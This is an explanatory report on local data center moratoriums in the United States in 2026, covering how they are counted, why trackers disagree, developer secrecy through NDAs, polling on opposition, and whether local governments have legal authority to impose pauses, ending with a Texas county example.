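# Local moratoriums on data centers in the United States, 2026

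## What a data center moratorium is and how many there are

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on new data centers. A city, county or township stops accepting, processing or approving applications to build them, to give officials time to study the effects and write permanent rules. Local governments in the United States rarely adopted such moratoriums before 2025 but adopted several hundred in 2026, as construction for artificial intelligence (AI) met opposition from residents worried about electric bills, water, air, noise and jobs.

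### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers, together with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Email, bank records and streaming video have depended on data centers for decades. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, attributes the recent growth in demand to generative AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage. Training a large AI model requires thousands of power-hungry chips running side by side for weeks, and serving it to users requires more chips. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, notes that the new AI campuses need much more land, energy and water than the data centers of the 2000s and 2010s, and that developers plan to build two-thirds of new facilities in rural places. Deseret News (2026) counted about 700 large centers under construction in the spring, compared with 3,000 already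 operating, and cited a University of Utah report that average capacity per facility had more than quadrupled in a decade.

Capacity here is measured in megawatts (MW), a unit for the rate of electricity use that is usually used to describe a data center's size. Several laws use a figure of 50 MW. A center drawing 50 MW around the clock uses 438,000 megawatt-hours a year (50 MW × 8,760 hours), as much as about 42,000 average American households using roughly 10.5 megawatt-hours each. That is an upper limit, since few centers run at full capacity all year. At 70 percent of capacity, the equivalent is about 29,000 households.

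The largest data centers, usually built for one big technology company, are called "hyperscale", but lawmakers have not agreed on where hyperscale starts, so pauses on hyperscale data centers can cover quite different buildings in different places. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for centers of 20 MW or more, according to Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, a University of Oslo study. New York set its threshold at 50 MW. The thresholds in the state bills listed in the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* range from 1 MW to 100 MW.

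### Who decides what

Cities and counties control land use through zoning, which divides their territory into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the list allows data centers "by right", a developer who meets the written standards needs no discretionary vote or public hearing. Many counties have been ending by-right approval for data centers. Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia, for example, now require special permits, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, and these permits involve site assessments, noise studies and hearings. A local moratorium pauses these land-use approvals but doesn't change electricity prices or environmental permits.

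States mostly control electricity prices. State utility commissions approve what investor-owned electric companies charge ratepayers, the customers who pay regulated prices. (Cities that own their electric utility, and customer-owned cooperatives, usually set their own prices.) Pennsylvania legislators therefore wrote a state bill to put data centers of 25 MW or more in a separate rate class, and S&P Global (2026) reports that it reached the state Senate. California lawmakers told their utility commission to report on how data centers affect the grid and ratepayers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for statewide pauses, points out that a data center in one town can raise bills across an electric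 company's territory. That territory normally includes many towns, so a town with a moratorium may still share the cost of a data center next door.

State and federal agencies issue the air and water permits for data centers. State regulators issue most permits for backup generators, on-site gas turbines and wastewater discharge, largely under federal law. Many states also license large withdrawals from rivers and aquifers. Federal agencies issue some permits directly, such as those for filling wetlands. A local water utility may still decide whether to supply the site.

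Maryland illustrates the split between local and state powers. S&P Global (2026) reported in August that Montgomery County had approved an 18-month moratorium on data centers of 25 MW or more. One council member wanted answers about the Potomac River and electricity rates before the county adopted lasting rules. The county could withhold building permits in the meantime, but making data centers pay for their own energy upgrades required a state law, the Utility RELIEF Act, signed in May. States can also take land-use authority back from local governments, which lawyers call preemption.

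### Moratorium, ban, restriction

Unlike a ban, a moratorium has an end date. Most moratoriums last six to twelve months, according to Moratorium Nation (2026), an open dataset compiled by the researcher Michael Bommarito. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), written for the meeting-monitoring company GatherGov, gives a wider range of six to eighteen months, with twelve the most common first term. Monterey Park, California, passed a ban by public vote in June 2026, with more than 88 percent in favor, and only another public vote can undo it. Inventories use the broader term "restriction" for moratoriums, bans and other ordinances that limit data centers, such as a zoning change that removes them from most districts.

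Lists of moratoriums can include indefinite bans. Moratorium Nation's *North Carolina Moratoria* includes Clay County but gives the duration as "Indefinite prohibition, not a temporary moratorium". Headlines about places that have "paused data centers" are also misleading, because a moratorium normally applies only to future projects. According to News From The States, Denver's one-year moratorium of May 2026 did not affect the roughly 50 data centers already operating in the city and still allowed some construction, including a contested CoreSite project in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood.

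### From 2018 to autumn 2026

The earliest entries in Moratorium Nation are a handful of pauses on cryptocurrency mining in Washington State in 2018. Crypto mines, like data centers, are warehouses of computers that use a lot of power. Very few moratoriums followed until 2023. The pace picked up sharply in 2025, with Georgia an early center, and jumped again in early 2026. Local governments enacted more than 130 moratoriums in the first four months of 2026, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Bommarito, 2026), though that count also includes moratoriums on solar, wind, battery storage and crypto mining.

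Birmingham's council voted for its 180-day pause on March 3. During the spring, Bloomington and Normal, Illinois, adopted six-month pauses and Huron County, Michigan, adopted a three-year pause, while Cheyenne, Wyoming, decided against one after a lengthy hearing, according to News From The States. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans did not want a data center near them. Two years earlier, a county might have seen one as a gift, according to the National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously in June for a 150-day pause. At the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) cited a count by the news site The Information of more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023.

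Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that by August 5, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. By early September, New York and Texas also had statewide blocks, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). Many local governments were by then acting without a proposed project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) called this shift a new phase. In Miklian's data, 256 of the 445 counties with a restriction had no recorded data center project. As of October 7, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

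### Why the counts disagree

In the second half of 2026, a reader could find a national total of 54, 76, 603 or 632 moratoriums, each from a respectable-looking source. Growth in the number of moratoriums explains a little of the difference, but most of it comes from what each tracker counts and how thorough its search is.

The lowest figure, 54 local moratoriums, comes from a report that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, released on July 29. S&P Global's article on the report gives no counting method, but describes it as the product of discussions with more than 150 people from industry, utilities, government and community groups, which suggests that counting ordinances was not its main purpose. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* put the number of localities with an approved pause at 100 or more that same summer, so the figure of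 54 is reliable only as a minimum.

In August the National League of Cities, which represents city governments, released a tracker of 76 cities, counties and towns that had "at least attempted" a moratorium or permanent ban. The total includes a few failed attempts, such as Cheyenne's. The league separately lists 28 places with other data center ordinances. The tracker is meant to show officials what their peers have done, and it is more useful as a source of examples than as a full count. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) also cites a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. If that count is right, the national total is well above 76.

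Miklian cites the figure of 603 from Moratorium Nation, and outsiders can trace how it was compiled more closely than they can for the other counts. Moratorium Nation's *Methodology* describes how Bommarito used AI research agents to search municipal websites, agenda portals, board minutes and news archives in all 50 states. The agents gathered about 4,400 documents. Language models sorted the documents and extracted the terms of each measure, and a manual review followed. Each row in the dataset represents one legal action, however many documents mention it. The April 2026 release had 222 rows across five industries and 30 states.

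Miklian counted 603 adopted restrictions in 445 counties, using a later snapshot of 685 rows. Of these restrictions, 534 are dated 2026, 58 are dated 2025 and 11 are earlier. To reach that count, he kept the 642 rows that belonged to a place and had a usable date from January 2017 on, narrowed them to the 617 that named data centers, and dropped 14 that were still pending.

The dataset probably misses some restrictions and wrongly includes others. Moratorium Nation's *Known gaps and limitations* (2026) calls it a lower bound because small townships that post nothing online are nearly impossible to find. The systematic search also ran only from May to July, so coverage is likely thin for the last months of Miklian's study period, which extends to October. The compilers marked 234 of the 603 rows as needing a check against the source. Excluding all of them would be far too strict, but would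 still leave 369. The county figure is about one in seven of the country's counties and county equivalents, but it includes every county where any government has adopted a restriction, and a city's ordinance binds only land within the city.

GatherGov's count of 632 jurisdictions is the largest of the four and the easiest to misread, because fewer than half of them had adopted or extended a moratorium. The company sells alerts about local meetings to developers and investors, who have more reason to buy them if moratoriums are common. It searches the agendas and minutes of more than 9,000 cities and counties, and an AI model assigns each discussion to a stage. Of the 632 jurisdictions that "Hit Pause" in Adhikari's headline, 270 had adopted a moratorium and 25 had extended one, for a total of 295. Another 120 had introduced an ordinance or held a first reading, the first of the two votes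 that many local governments need, and 232 had ordered a staff study or legal review. These figures add up to 647, and Adhikari does not explain the excess of 15. The 632 excludes another 172 jurisdictions where residents had asked for a pause but the council had not yet acted. GatherGov counts those in a broader total of 1,030 jurisdictions with any moratorium activity in their meetings.

GatherGov's count of 295 adoptions is lower than Moratorium Nation's 603 partly because GatherGov counts places, while Moratorium Nation counts legal actions, of which one place can have several. GatherGov also covers only cities and counties, while Moratorium Nation includes townships, which hold zoning power in states such as Michigan and Ohio. GatherGov's count starts in January 2026, but that explains little of the gap, since nearly nine-tenths of the 603 actions date from 2026. These differences may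 not explain the whole gap. Other tallies are closer to the higher figure. Heatmap, an energy news site, had counted over 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers by August, according to Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. Tilton used nearly 700 measures from the mapping group FracTracker Alliance, of which 84 percent, or fewer than 590, were enacted. She calls them "bans", but they include moratoriums and zoning updates.

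Outlets most often mislabel counts when they repeat another outlet's number. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* divided a spring tracker's 69 jurisdictions into 50 active measures, four permanent bans, three proposals and various others, some of them expired. Deseret News reported the same 69 as places with active moratoriums. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counts at least 26 California measures "passed or proposed" since June.

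| Claim | Figure that fits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Local governments have adopted this many restrictions | 603 on record since 2017 | Miklian |
| Restrictions have spread this widely | 445 counties with at least one inside their borders | Miklian |
| This many places adopted or extended a moratorium in 2026 | 295 by early September, from meeting records | Adhikari |
| This many places have formally taken up the question | 632, including drafts and studies | Adhikari |
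| Other cities have tried this, and here is how | 76 attempts at a pause or ban | Route Fifty |
| There were at least this many moratoriums in July 2026 | 54 | S&P Global |

The number of moratoriums in force on a given day is less certain. Miklian lists 502 restrictions as still active in their original form and another 46 that governments have extended. Of the rest, 30 gave way to a replacement, 19 ran out and officials rescinded six. But short moratoriums can expire before anyone updates these records. Birmingham's 180-day moratorium, counted from the March vote, ended on August 30 unless the council renewed it. Confirming whether a particular town's moratorium is still in force requires reading its ordinance and any later vote to extend it.

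## How residents learn of a project and organize across party lines

Residents often learn about a planned data center late, which delays any campaign against it. By then the developer may have been talking with local officials for a year or more, under agreements that forbid the officials to discuss the project in public.

### Confidentiality agreements and code names

Developers usually keep projects secret through nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), in which officials promise not to reveal what a developer tells them. In Louisiana the agreements cover even the company's name, according to Type Investigations (2026), so officials refer to projects by code names such as "Project Gondor". Some Louisiana legislators signed general NDAs covering any project they discuss with the state's economic development department. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center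 talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that at least five state senators, a parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs for Delta Forge 1, a $3.6 billion Louisiana campus, under the names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Crews were clearing the ground by late August.

Developers also file paperwork through shell companies, so a resident who looks up a land sale finds an unfamiliar name. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in a majority, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and worked with apparent shell companies. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to figures cited in AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. Wisconsin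 Watch found NDAs in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin. The Minnesota Star Tribune asked 12 Minnesota cities, and only four had never signed one. By contrast, McFarland (2026) interviewed six mayors and county chairs, including Cheyenne's mayor, for *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*, and all six said they had never signed one.

The Frontier (2026) reports that Claremore, Oklahoma, signed an NDA more than a year before the public heard of "Project Mustang". The city manager advised the developer to speak privately with members of the local tax incentive district before holding a public meeting. In a companion article, The Frontier found that some Oklahoma officials arranged one-on-one briefings to avoid open-meeting rules, which generally apply only when enough members of a board gather. The Texas Tribune reports that Crusoe, the developer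 building a very large data center in Abilene, Texas, told grid officials that local outreach typically starts after work on land, contractors and financing has begun.

Defenders of NDAs say the agreements protect trade secrets and competitive advantage, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. A developer buying farmland has another reason for secrecy, because sellers will ask for more if they know a trillion-dollar company wants their land. That reason no longer applies once the developer has the land under contract, though trade secrets may still need protection. Some attorneys told The Frontier that NDAs are unenforceable against public officials. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to ban or limit NDAs, but only Delaware's had cleared the legislature by August 21, Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited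 success*. Business groups opposed the bills.

### Florida's records exemption

Some states also allow secrecy by statute. In Florida, a company considering a move or expansion can ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential. If the company asks before signing an incentive agreement, the information is exempt from public records law for 12 months, unless someone discloses it sooner. Most companies can then request another 12 months. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026) removed that extension for data centers, reducing their maximum confidentiality period from 24 months to 12.

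The summary in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 484* describes the exemption as existing law that the act narrowed, though some news reports say the act created it. Sexton (2026), in *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers*, reports that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted much more disclosure but the House refused, and that the final act still allows companies to sign NDAs with state agencies.

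Even 12 months of confidentiality can cover the period when a county decides whether to try to attract a project. DeSoto County, in southwest Florida, had supported a proposed campus of more than a dozen data centers and tried to fast-track it, hoping for millions in tax revenue. Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026) notes that the outlet's earlier reporting on the project relied heavily on public records. If the developer had requested confidentiality, residents might not have learned of the plan until the developer applied for rezoning, which requires a public hearing.

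### What local news adds

When officials can't discuss a project, residents depend on reporters to learn about it. Miklian looked for news coverage of the first recorded project in each of 191 counties, using projects that appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. In counties with three or more news outlets, the press had covered 60 percent of these projects by the month they entered his records, compared with 40 percent in other counties. In 15 counties, news stories also included the date of the next official meeting or vote on the project. The median notice was 12 days, and residents took part in 11 of those counties. That is little time to read a rezoning application and find a lawyer, but 15 counties are too few to support a national estimate.

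Early organizing was more common in counties with early coverage. Miklian found recorded citizen action by the announcement month in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and in 9 of 96 without it. Governments adopted restrictions at about the same rate in both groups. In the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted one, as did 10 of 82 without it. Counties with several outlets probably also have more people and more organized groups, which could explain some of the difference in citizen action.

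### Reasons for opposition

Opponents of data centers object to secrecy as well as to the projects' effects. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) used an AI model to label 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then grouped the opposing posts by argument. Of the opposing posts, 43 percent were about water and power use, and 34 percent were about contested approvals and secrecy. Another 13 percent were political, many of them about Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a national pause, and 8 percent asked who would profit and who would pay.

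These shares are a rough guide to which arguments circulate, partly because Reddit users aren't a representative sample of any town's residents. The labeling rules counted a post as opposed if it raised a concern about water, electricity, cost or health, which inflates the opposed share. The posts stop in January 2026, before most moratoriums, and some concern Canadian projects.

In an April web survey, Gallup asked opponents to explain in their own words why they were opposed. Half mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills.

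Pollsters disagree about how much electric bills drive opposition to data centers. Mike Greenfield, who runs the polling firm Embold Research, told Pluribus News that growing opposition is "mostly about energy costs." A Harvard and MIT poll of 1,000 people in November 2025 found that concerns about quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining who supported a local data center, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Both could be right, because two-thirds of people in that poll expected prices to rise, and such a common worry does little to distinguish supporters from opponents. It could still push the public as a whole toward opposition as bills go up.

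### Conservatives and progressives in the same room

The best-known conservative group is HumansFirst. Its co-founder Amy Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the 2009 populist movement against taxes and federal power. The group wants an "America First AI policy", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). It sees data centers as an infringement on liberty by unelected companies, and Kremer told TechRadar that the fight reflects a "disconnect between the elites and the base".

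Progressive groups more often talk about pollution and unequal burdens. The civil rights organization NAACP (2026) calls for organizing in "frontline communities" against water contamination, air pollution and unfair siting. *We the People*, a call to rally at an industry conference in Washington, demands a moratorium because its organizers believe technology companies are becoming "a second government" that will surveil and deport people.

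Residents of both parties can work together because they mostly want the same things from local government. They want officials to disclose a project before approving it, protect water supplies and hold the developer to its promises. They can make these demands without agreeing about climate change or immigration. In DeSoto County, residents packed commission meetings over noise, emissions and water, and a commissioner lamented that the board had lost the public's trust over the issue.

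Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, and his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, each released ads attacking the other's past support for data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a July Quinnipiac University poll, 56 percent of voters approved of Shapiro overall, but only 24 percent approved of his handling of data centers.

### How a pause spreads between counties

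A group active in two counties can bring a finished ordinance from one to the other, along with the name of an official who voted for it. Miklian tested whether such ties matter by following counties for three months after a connected county adopted its first restriction. Among neighboring counties that shared an opposition group, 5 of 54 monthly observations (9%) ended in a first restriction. Among counties that shared a group but not a border, 14 of 202 (7%) did. The usual rate is about one in 900 (0.1%).

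The large difference in this comparison may have other causes, because places that share a group also tend to be in the same state and face the same political conditions at the time. After Miklian accounted for these and other differences, the estimated increases were 5.8 and 1.4 percentage points a month, and both confidence intervals included zero. The records of group activity are also weak. In a check of 100 records, the source text fully supported the identification of the group in only seven. Copying between counties is plausible, but these data don't establish that shared groups cause it.

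In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused data center applications. Seven weeks later, the city council in Waterloo, in another Iowa county, adopted its own pause. Waterloo residents had pressed for it after learning that their city had offered a developer land for one dollar and tax breaks.

### The protests of July 18 and where the coalitions split

HumansFirst organized the first national day of protest, on July 18, and had rallies planned in at least 13 places a month beforehand. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reported 18 protests in Texas, 11 in Georgia and eight in California. Crowds were small where reporters counted them, with about a dozen people each in Atlanta and in Tyler, Texas, and about 50 in the California desert, where a proposed center could use 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year.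 The day showed that opponents could find an organizer almost anywhere, but it was much less clear how many people would follow one, since nobody had a national attendance figure.

Organizers disagree about moratoriums. Kremer and some others told Reuters that they did not support measures like New York's statewide pause. The NAACP, by contrast, lists "Call for Moratoriums When Needed" first among its targets for 2026.

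People who want a pause disagree about what should come after it. At DeSoto County's vote in July, Ed Johnson, who had lobbied for a moratorium, asked for two years so that the county could revise its development plan properly. Another resident, Wendy Midgett, wanted no data centers at all: "Ban it, period." Commissioners chose one year. A protester in Frederick, Maryland, told DW that she was fine with data centers "in the right place" but not on prime farmland, which zoning could address without a ban.

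Jobs and climate also divide people. Some July 18 organizers asked for well-paying union jobs, which a community gets only if a project is built. The developer in DeSoto County proposes a data center that runs on its own gas plant, which may reassure residents worried about the grid but alarm those worried about emissions.

Kremer also objects to "the dangerous AI systems being built within" data centers, which setbacks and noise limits don't address. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons but treat supporting or opposing a data center as a judgment on the AI industry.

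*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that opposition rose 12 points between spring and summer while views of AI's effect on the country did not change. Heavy users of AI, who are more optimistic about it, opposed local data centers about as often as people who never use it. Distrust of AI may help explain why data centers start out less popular than warehouses, but it can't easily explain why opposition rose so much in four months.

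### What the polls measure

In nearly every national poll since spring 2026, more people have opposed data centers than supported them, but the share opposed has ranged from about 41 to 75 percent. In Gallup's March 2–18 poll, the most widely quoted, 71 percent opposed a data center in their area, 48 percent strongly, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant. In Politico's July poll, only 41 percent opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to BTW Media.

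The rise in opposition is easier to establish than its level, because several pollsters repeated their own questions. Opposition in Politico's polling was up from 28 percent in January, while support had fallen from 37 to 24 percent. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that 26 percent of voters opposed local construction in March 2025 and 65 percent did in April 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9. Since January, the share calling data centers mostly bad for nearby quality of life had risen from 30 to 49 percent, and the share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs had risen from 38 to 50 percent (Kennedy, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026).

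Two more polls came out in August, with very different results. One for Heatmap's research arm found that three-quarters of registered voters opposed a data center near where they live, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The other, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, found that 46 percent opposed one in their community, which still made data centers the least popular of ten kinds of development, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026). In October, Cawley's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reported a poll in which nearly two-thirds were opposed.

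| Poll, 2026 | Dates | Sample | Location in the question | Support | Oppose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | Their area | 27% | 71% | Gallup |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters | Their local area | 25–26% | 65% | Change Research |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | Their area | 14% | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
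| Politico/Public First | July | US adults | Within three miles of home | 24% | 41% | BTW Media |
| Heatmap Pro/Embold | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | Near where they live | Not given | 75% | NationofChange |
| ITIF/Public First | August | US adults | Their community | 26% | 46% | Route Fifty |

Much of the difference between the polls comes from how many people took neither side. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, and only 3 percent of respondents declined to pick one. In Annenberg's poll, 25 percent neither supported nor opposed, and in Politico's, 35 percent took neither side. Among those who took a side, opponents make up 72 percent in Gallup's poll, 81 percent in Annenberg's and 63 percent in Politico's. Counting only those people closes most of the gap between Gallup and Politico. Politico polled later and named a specific short distance,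 both of which should have raised opposition, so the remaining gap may come from its sample or from the questions that came first.

Opposition to data centers is higher when the proposed site is closer to home. In Change Research's April survey, 53 percent opposed building them nationally, 65 percent in their local area and 73 to 74 percent on property near their homes. Mentioning AI had little effect. The firm gave some people a version that named AI and others a version that described storing and processing data. National opposition was 55 percent in the version that named AI and 51 percent in the other, and the local answers barely differed.

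Pollsters asked 2,585 voters in June whether local governments should be cautious about data centers or encourage them because they create jobs and tax revenue. Only 24 percent chose encouragement, even though the question included reasons for it, according to The Answer San Diego's *Local governments should be cautious about data center approvals* (2026). But "cautious" is a mild word, and someone who would eventually approve a project could also choose it.

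A poll result from the firm Milltown, reported by KFGO, may be the most relevant one for a council considering a moratorium. Respondents narrowly favored a data center near their home, 38 to 34 percent, but supported a moratorium on new construction by 49 to 16 percent. Some people evidently want time to examine a project they might accept, so a poll on opposition to data centers is poor evidence of support for a pause, and vice versa.

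How bipartisan the opposition looks also depends on the poll. Gallup (2026) found 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed, and Annenberg found 69 and 54 percent. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that in Politico's July poll, 53 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were opposed, while Donald Trump's voters were evenly split, with 33 percent opposed and 34 percent in support. Democrats were more opposed than Republicans in all three polls, and a majority of Republicans were opposed in two.

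Most of these answers are about a hypothetical data center. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans say they know they live near a data center, although a Pew analysis found that about 38 percent live within five miles of one.

### The supporters, and who comes to a hearing

Supporters are a minority in most of these polls, but some have a lot at stake. Building trades unions expect years of work for electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers, often followed by more when the campus expands. Chambers of commerce point to contracts for local firms and to large tax payments from a business that adds few children to the schools. Landowners may be able to sell for far more than a farmer would pay, and can reasonably object when neighbors who don't own the land want to block the sale. In Gallup's April survey, 55 percent of people who favored a local data center cited jobs and 13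 percent cited tax revenue.

ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, also makes a national argument for data centers. In a statement, he compares them to highways in the age of the automobile and says that blocking them would reduce investment in the country and leave it less able to compete. That argument has a weakness at a county hearing, where residents are asked to accept local burdens for a benefit spread over the whole country. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, told Reuters that it works with residents and officials to reduce harm to households and businesses.

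Supporters of a data center can easily be absent from a hearing. A union electrician who might get work on the site may live two counties away, and a landowner with a sale pending may prefer not to argue with neighbors in public. Miklian cites research finding that homeowners with time to attend have outsized influence over land-use decisions, and that residents who speak at meetings about data centers tend to be less supportive than local officials. Those who attend are also a small share of the town. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, where officials kept a Meta data center hidden for more than a year, 300 people at a meeting would be under 2 percent of the 16,000 residents.

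People who stay home from meetings may also oppose data centers. Annenberg found opposition highest among adults under 30, at 70 percent, and lowest among those 65 and older, at 57 percent, so a meeting attended mostly by retirees could understate it. In November 2026, voters went against the developers' side on all 42 data center ballot questions that Miklian identified.

A crowded hearing is good evidence that some residents care enough to give up an evening, and it's often where officials first hear about a dry well or a school close to the site. But officials can't tell from a hearing what share of the town agrees. For that they would need a random-sample survey of residents, with separate questions about the proposed site, data centers in general and a temporary pause.

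## Whether a local government may impose a pause

Cities, counties and townships get their powers from their states, including any power to impose a pause. States grant these powers in two main ways. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government may do only what the state has authorized, and any reasonable doubt about its authority counts against it. Under home rule, a local government may run its own affairs unless the state forbids it.

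Many states give home rule to some local governments but not others. Michigan's cities have home rule, but its townships have only the powers that the legislature gives them, according to the 50-state survey in Bommarito's April 2026 paper, *Moratorium Nation*. A city's moratorium is therefore weak evidence that a neighboring township has the authority to adopt one.

### States with a moratorium statute

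A council is on the firmest ground where a state statute expressly allows moratoriums. Bommarito counts 13 states with such statutes, or 18 if he includes five with less complete ones. One of the 13 doesn't help with data centers, because Indiana's 2025 statute covers only electricity-generation projects. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* (2026) found no state with special procedures for data center moratoriums, so councils use statutes written for development in general. These are the main terms in seven states, mostly as Bommarito summarizes them:

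| State | First term | Longest total | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 2 years | Four-fifths vote; finding of a "current and immediate threat" |
| Maine | 180 days | No fixed limit | Shortage of public facilities or inadequate rules; progress before each renewal |
| Minnesota | 1 year | Extensions in limited cases | Link to comprehensive planning |
| New Hampshire | 1 year | 1 year | Planning board recommendation; "unusual circumstances" |
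| North Carolina | Reasonable period | No fixed limit | Four written statements; public hearing |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No fixed limit | Hearing and new findings at each renewal |
| Wisconsin | 12 months | 18 months | Hearing; link to comprehensive plan; not open to county boards |

Minnesota's statute is among the broadest. It lets a city "regulate, restrict, or prohibit any use" for up to a year while it plans. Eagan imposed a one-year moratorium in February 2026 to review its data center rules.

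California allows a much shorter initial moratorium and requires more evidence. Government Code section 65858 is for emergencies, so a council needs more than a bare majority and must identify a threat to public health, safety or welfare. Officials must also publish a written progress report ten days before the moratorium expires.

North Carolina sets no maximum length but makes the council justify the length it chooses. The ordinance must include four statements:

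- the problem, the alternatives that officials considered, and why those were inadequate
- the approvals that the moratorium suspends, and how suspending them will help
- an end date, and why the work needs that much time
- the actions officials will take during the pause, with a schedule

In North Carolina, a moratorium of 60 days or less needs a hearing with seven days' published notice, while a longer one needs the fuller notice the state requires for zoning changes. Officials can extend a moratorium only if they have taken all reasonable and feasible steps to finish the work it was meant to allow time for. Charlotte's council extended its 150-day moratorium in October, and the city now expects it to end by October 18, 2027, more than 16 months after it began.

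### Power implied from health and welfare

Most states have no moratorium statute, so councils there rely on the police power, their general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. In a 1989 opinion quoted by Columbia Law School, New York's attorney general presumed that a moratorium adopted ahead of a zoning plan was valid if its restrictions were reasonable and related to those purposes. Such opinions don't bind courts, but a New York trial court had already accepted reasonable "stop-gap" measures in 1955.

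Courts in these states generally ask whether the moratorium has a legitimate purpose, a reasonable length and a scope that fits the problem, and whether officials are actually working on new rules. Councils therefore can't be sure how long a pause may last. No Michigan appellate court has upheld a moratorium of more than six months, according to Moratorium Nation, yet many communities there have adopted one-year pauses, and Huron County adopted a three-year one. The lack of precedent doesn't make those pauses illegal, but if challenged, Huron County would have to win an argument that no Michigan government has yet won on appeal.

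Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that municipalities have no implied power to impose a moratorium, reasoning that the power to enact zoning doesn't necessarily include the power to suspend it. Virginia's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1975, when it struck down Fairfax County's freeze on site plans. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, concluded that it couldn't impose a blanket moratorium and instead spent more than a year ending by-right approval of data centers. New Jersey law bars nearly all moratoriums but allows one of up to six months when a qualified professional certifies a health danger in writing.

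Some governments adopt moratoriums anyway. Moratorium Nation lists a 2025 data center moratorium in Fluvanna County, Virginia, in its inventory but says elsewhere that Virginia has had none. An unlawful moratorium can remain in place until someone challenges it, so being listed in an inventory doesn't show that a moratorium is legal.

The survey's state-level labels can also mislead. It classifies Illinois as an implied-power state, but the statute it cites gives zoning power to municipalities, not counties. The Logan County board approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, and the county's state's attorney later declared it invalid. Olsen (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium declared invalid* that the county could then vote on a $5 billion data center as soon as August.

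### Hill County, Texas

Texas is one of Bommarito's 18 states, but its moratorium statute applies to cities, and Texas counties generally lack zoning power. Hill County's commissioners still voted 3–2 on May 12, 2026, to adopt a moratorium of up to a year. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the county attorney had told them at the hearing, "I don't believe you have the legal authority." The complaint also quotes two of the three commissioners who voted yes as acknowledging that the measure was illegal.

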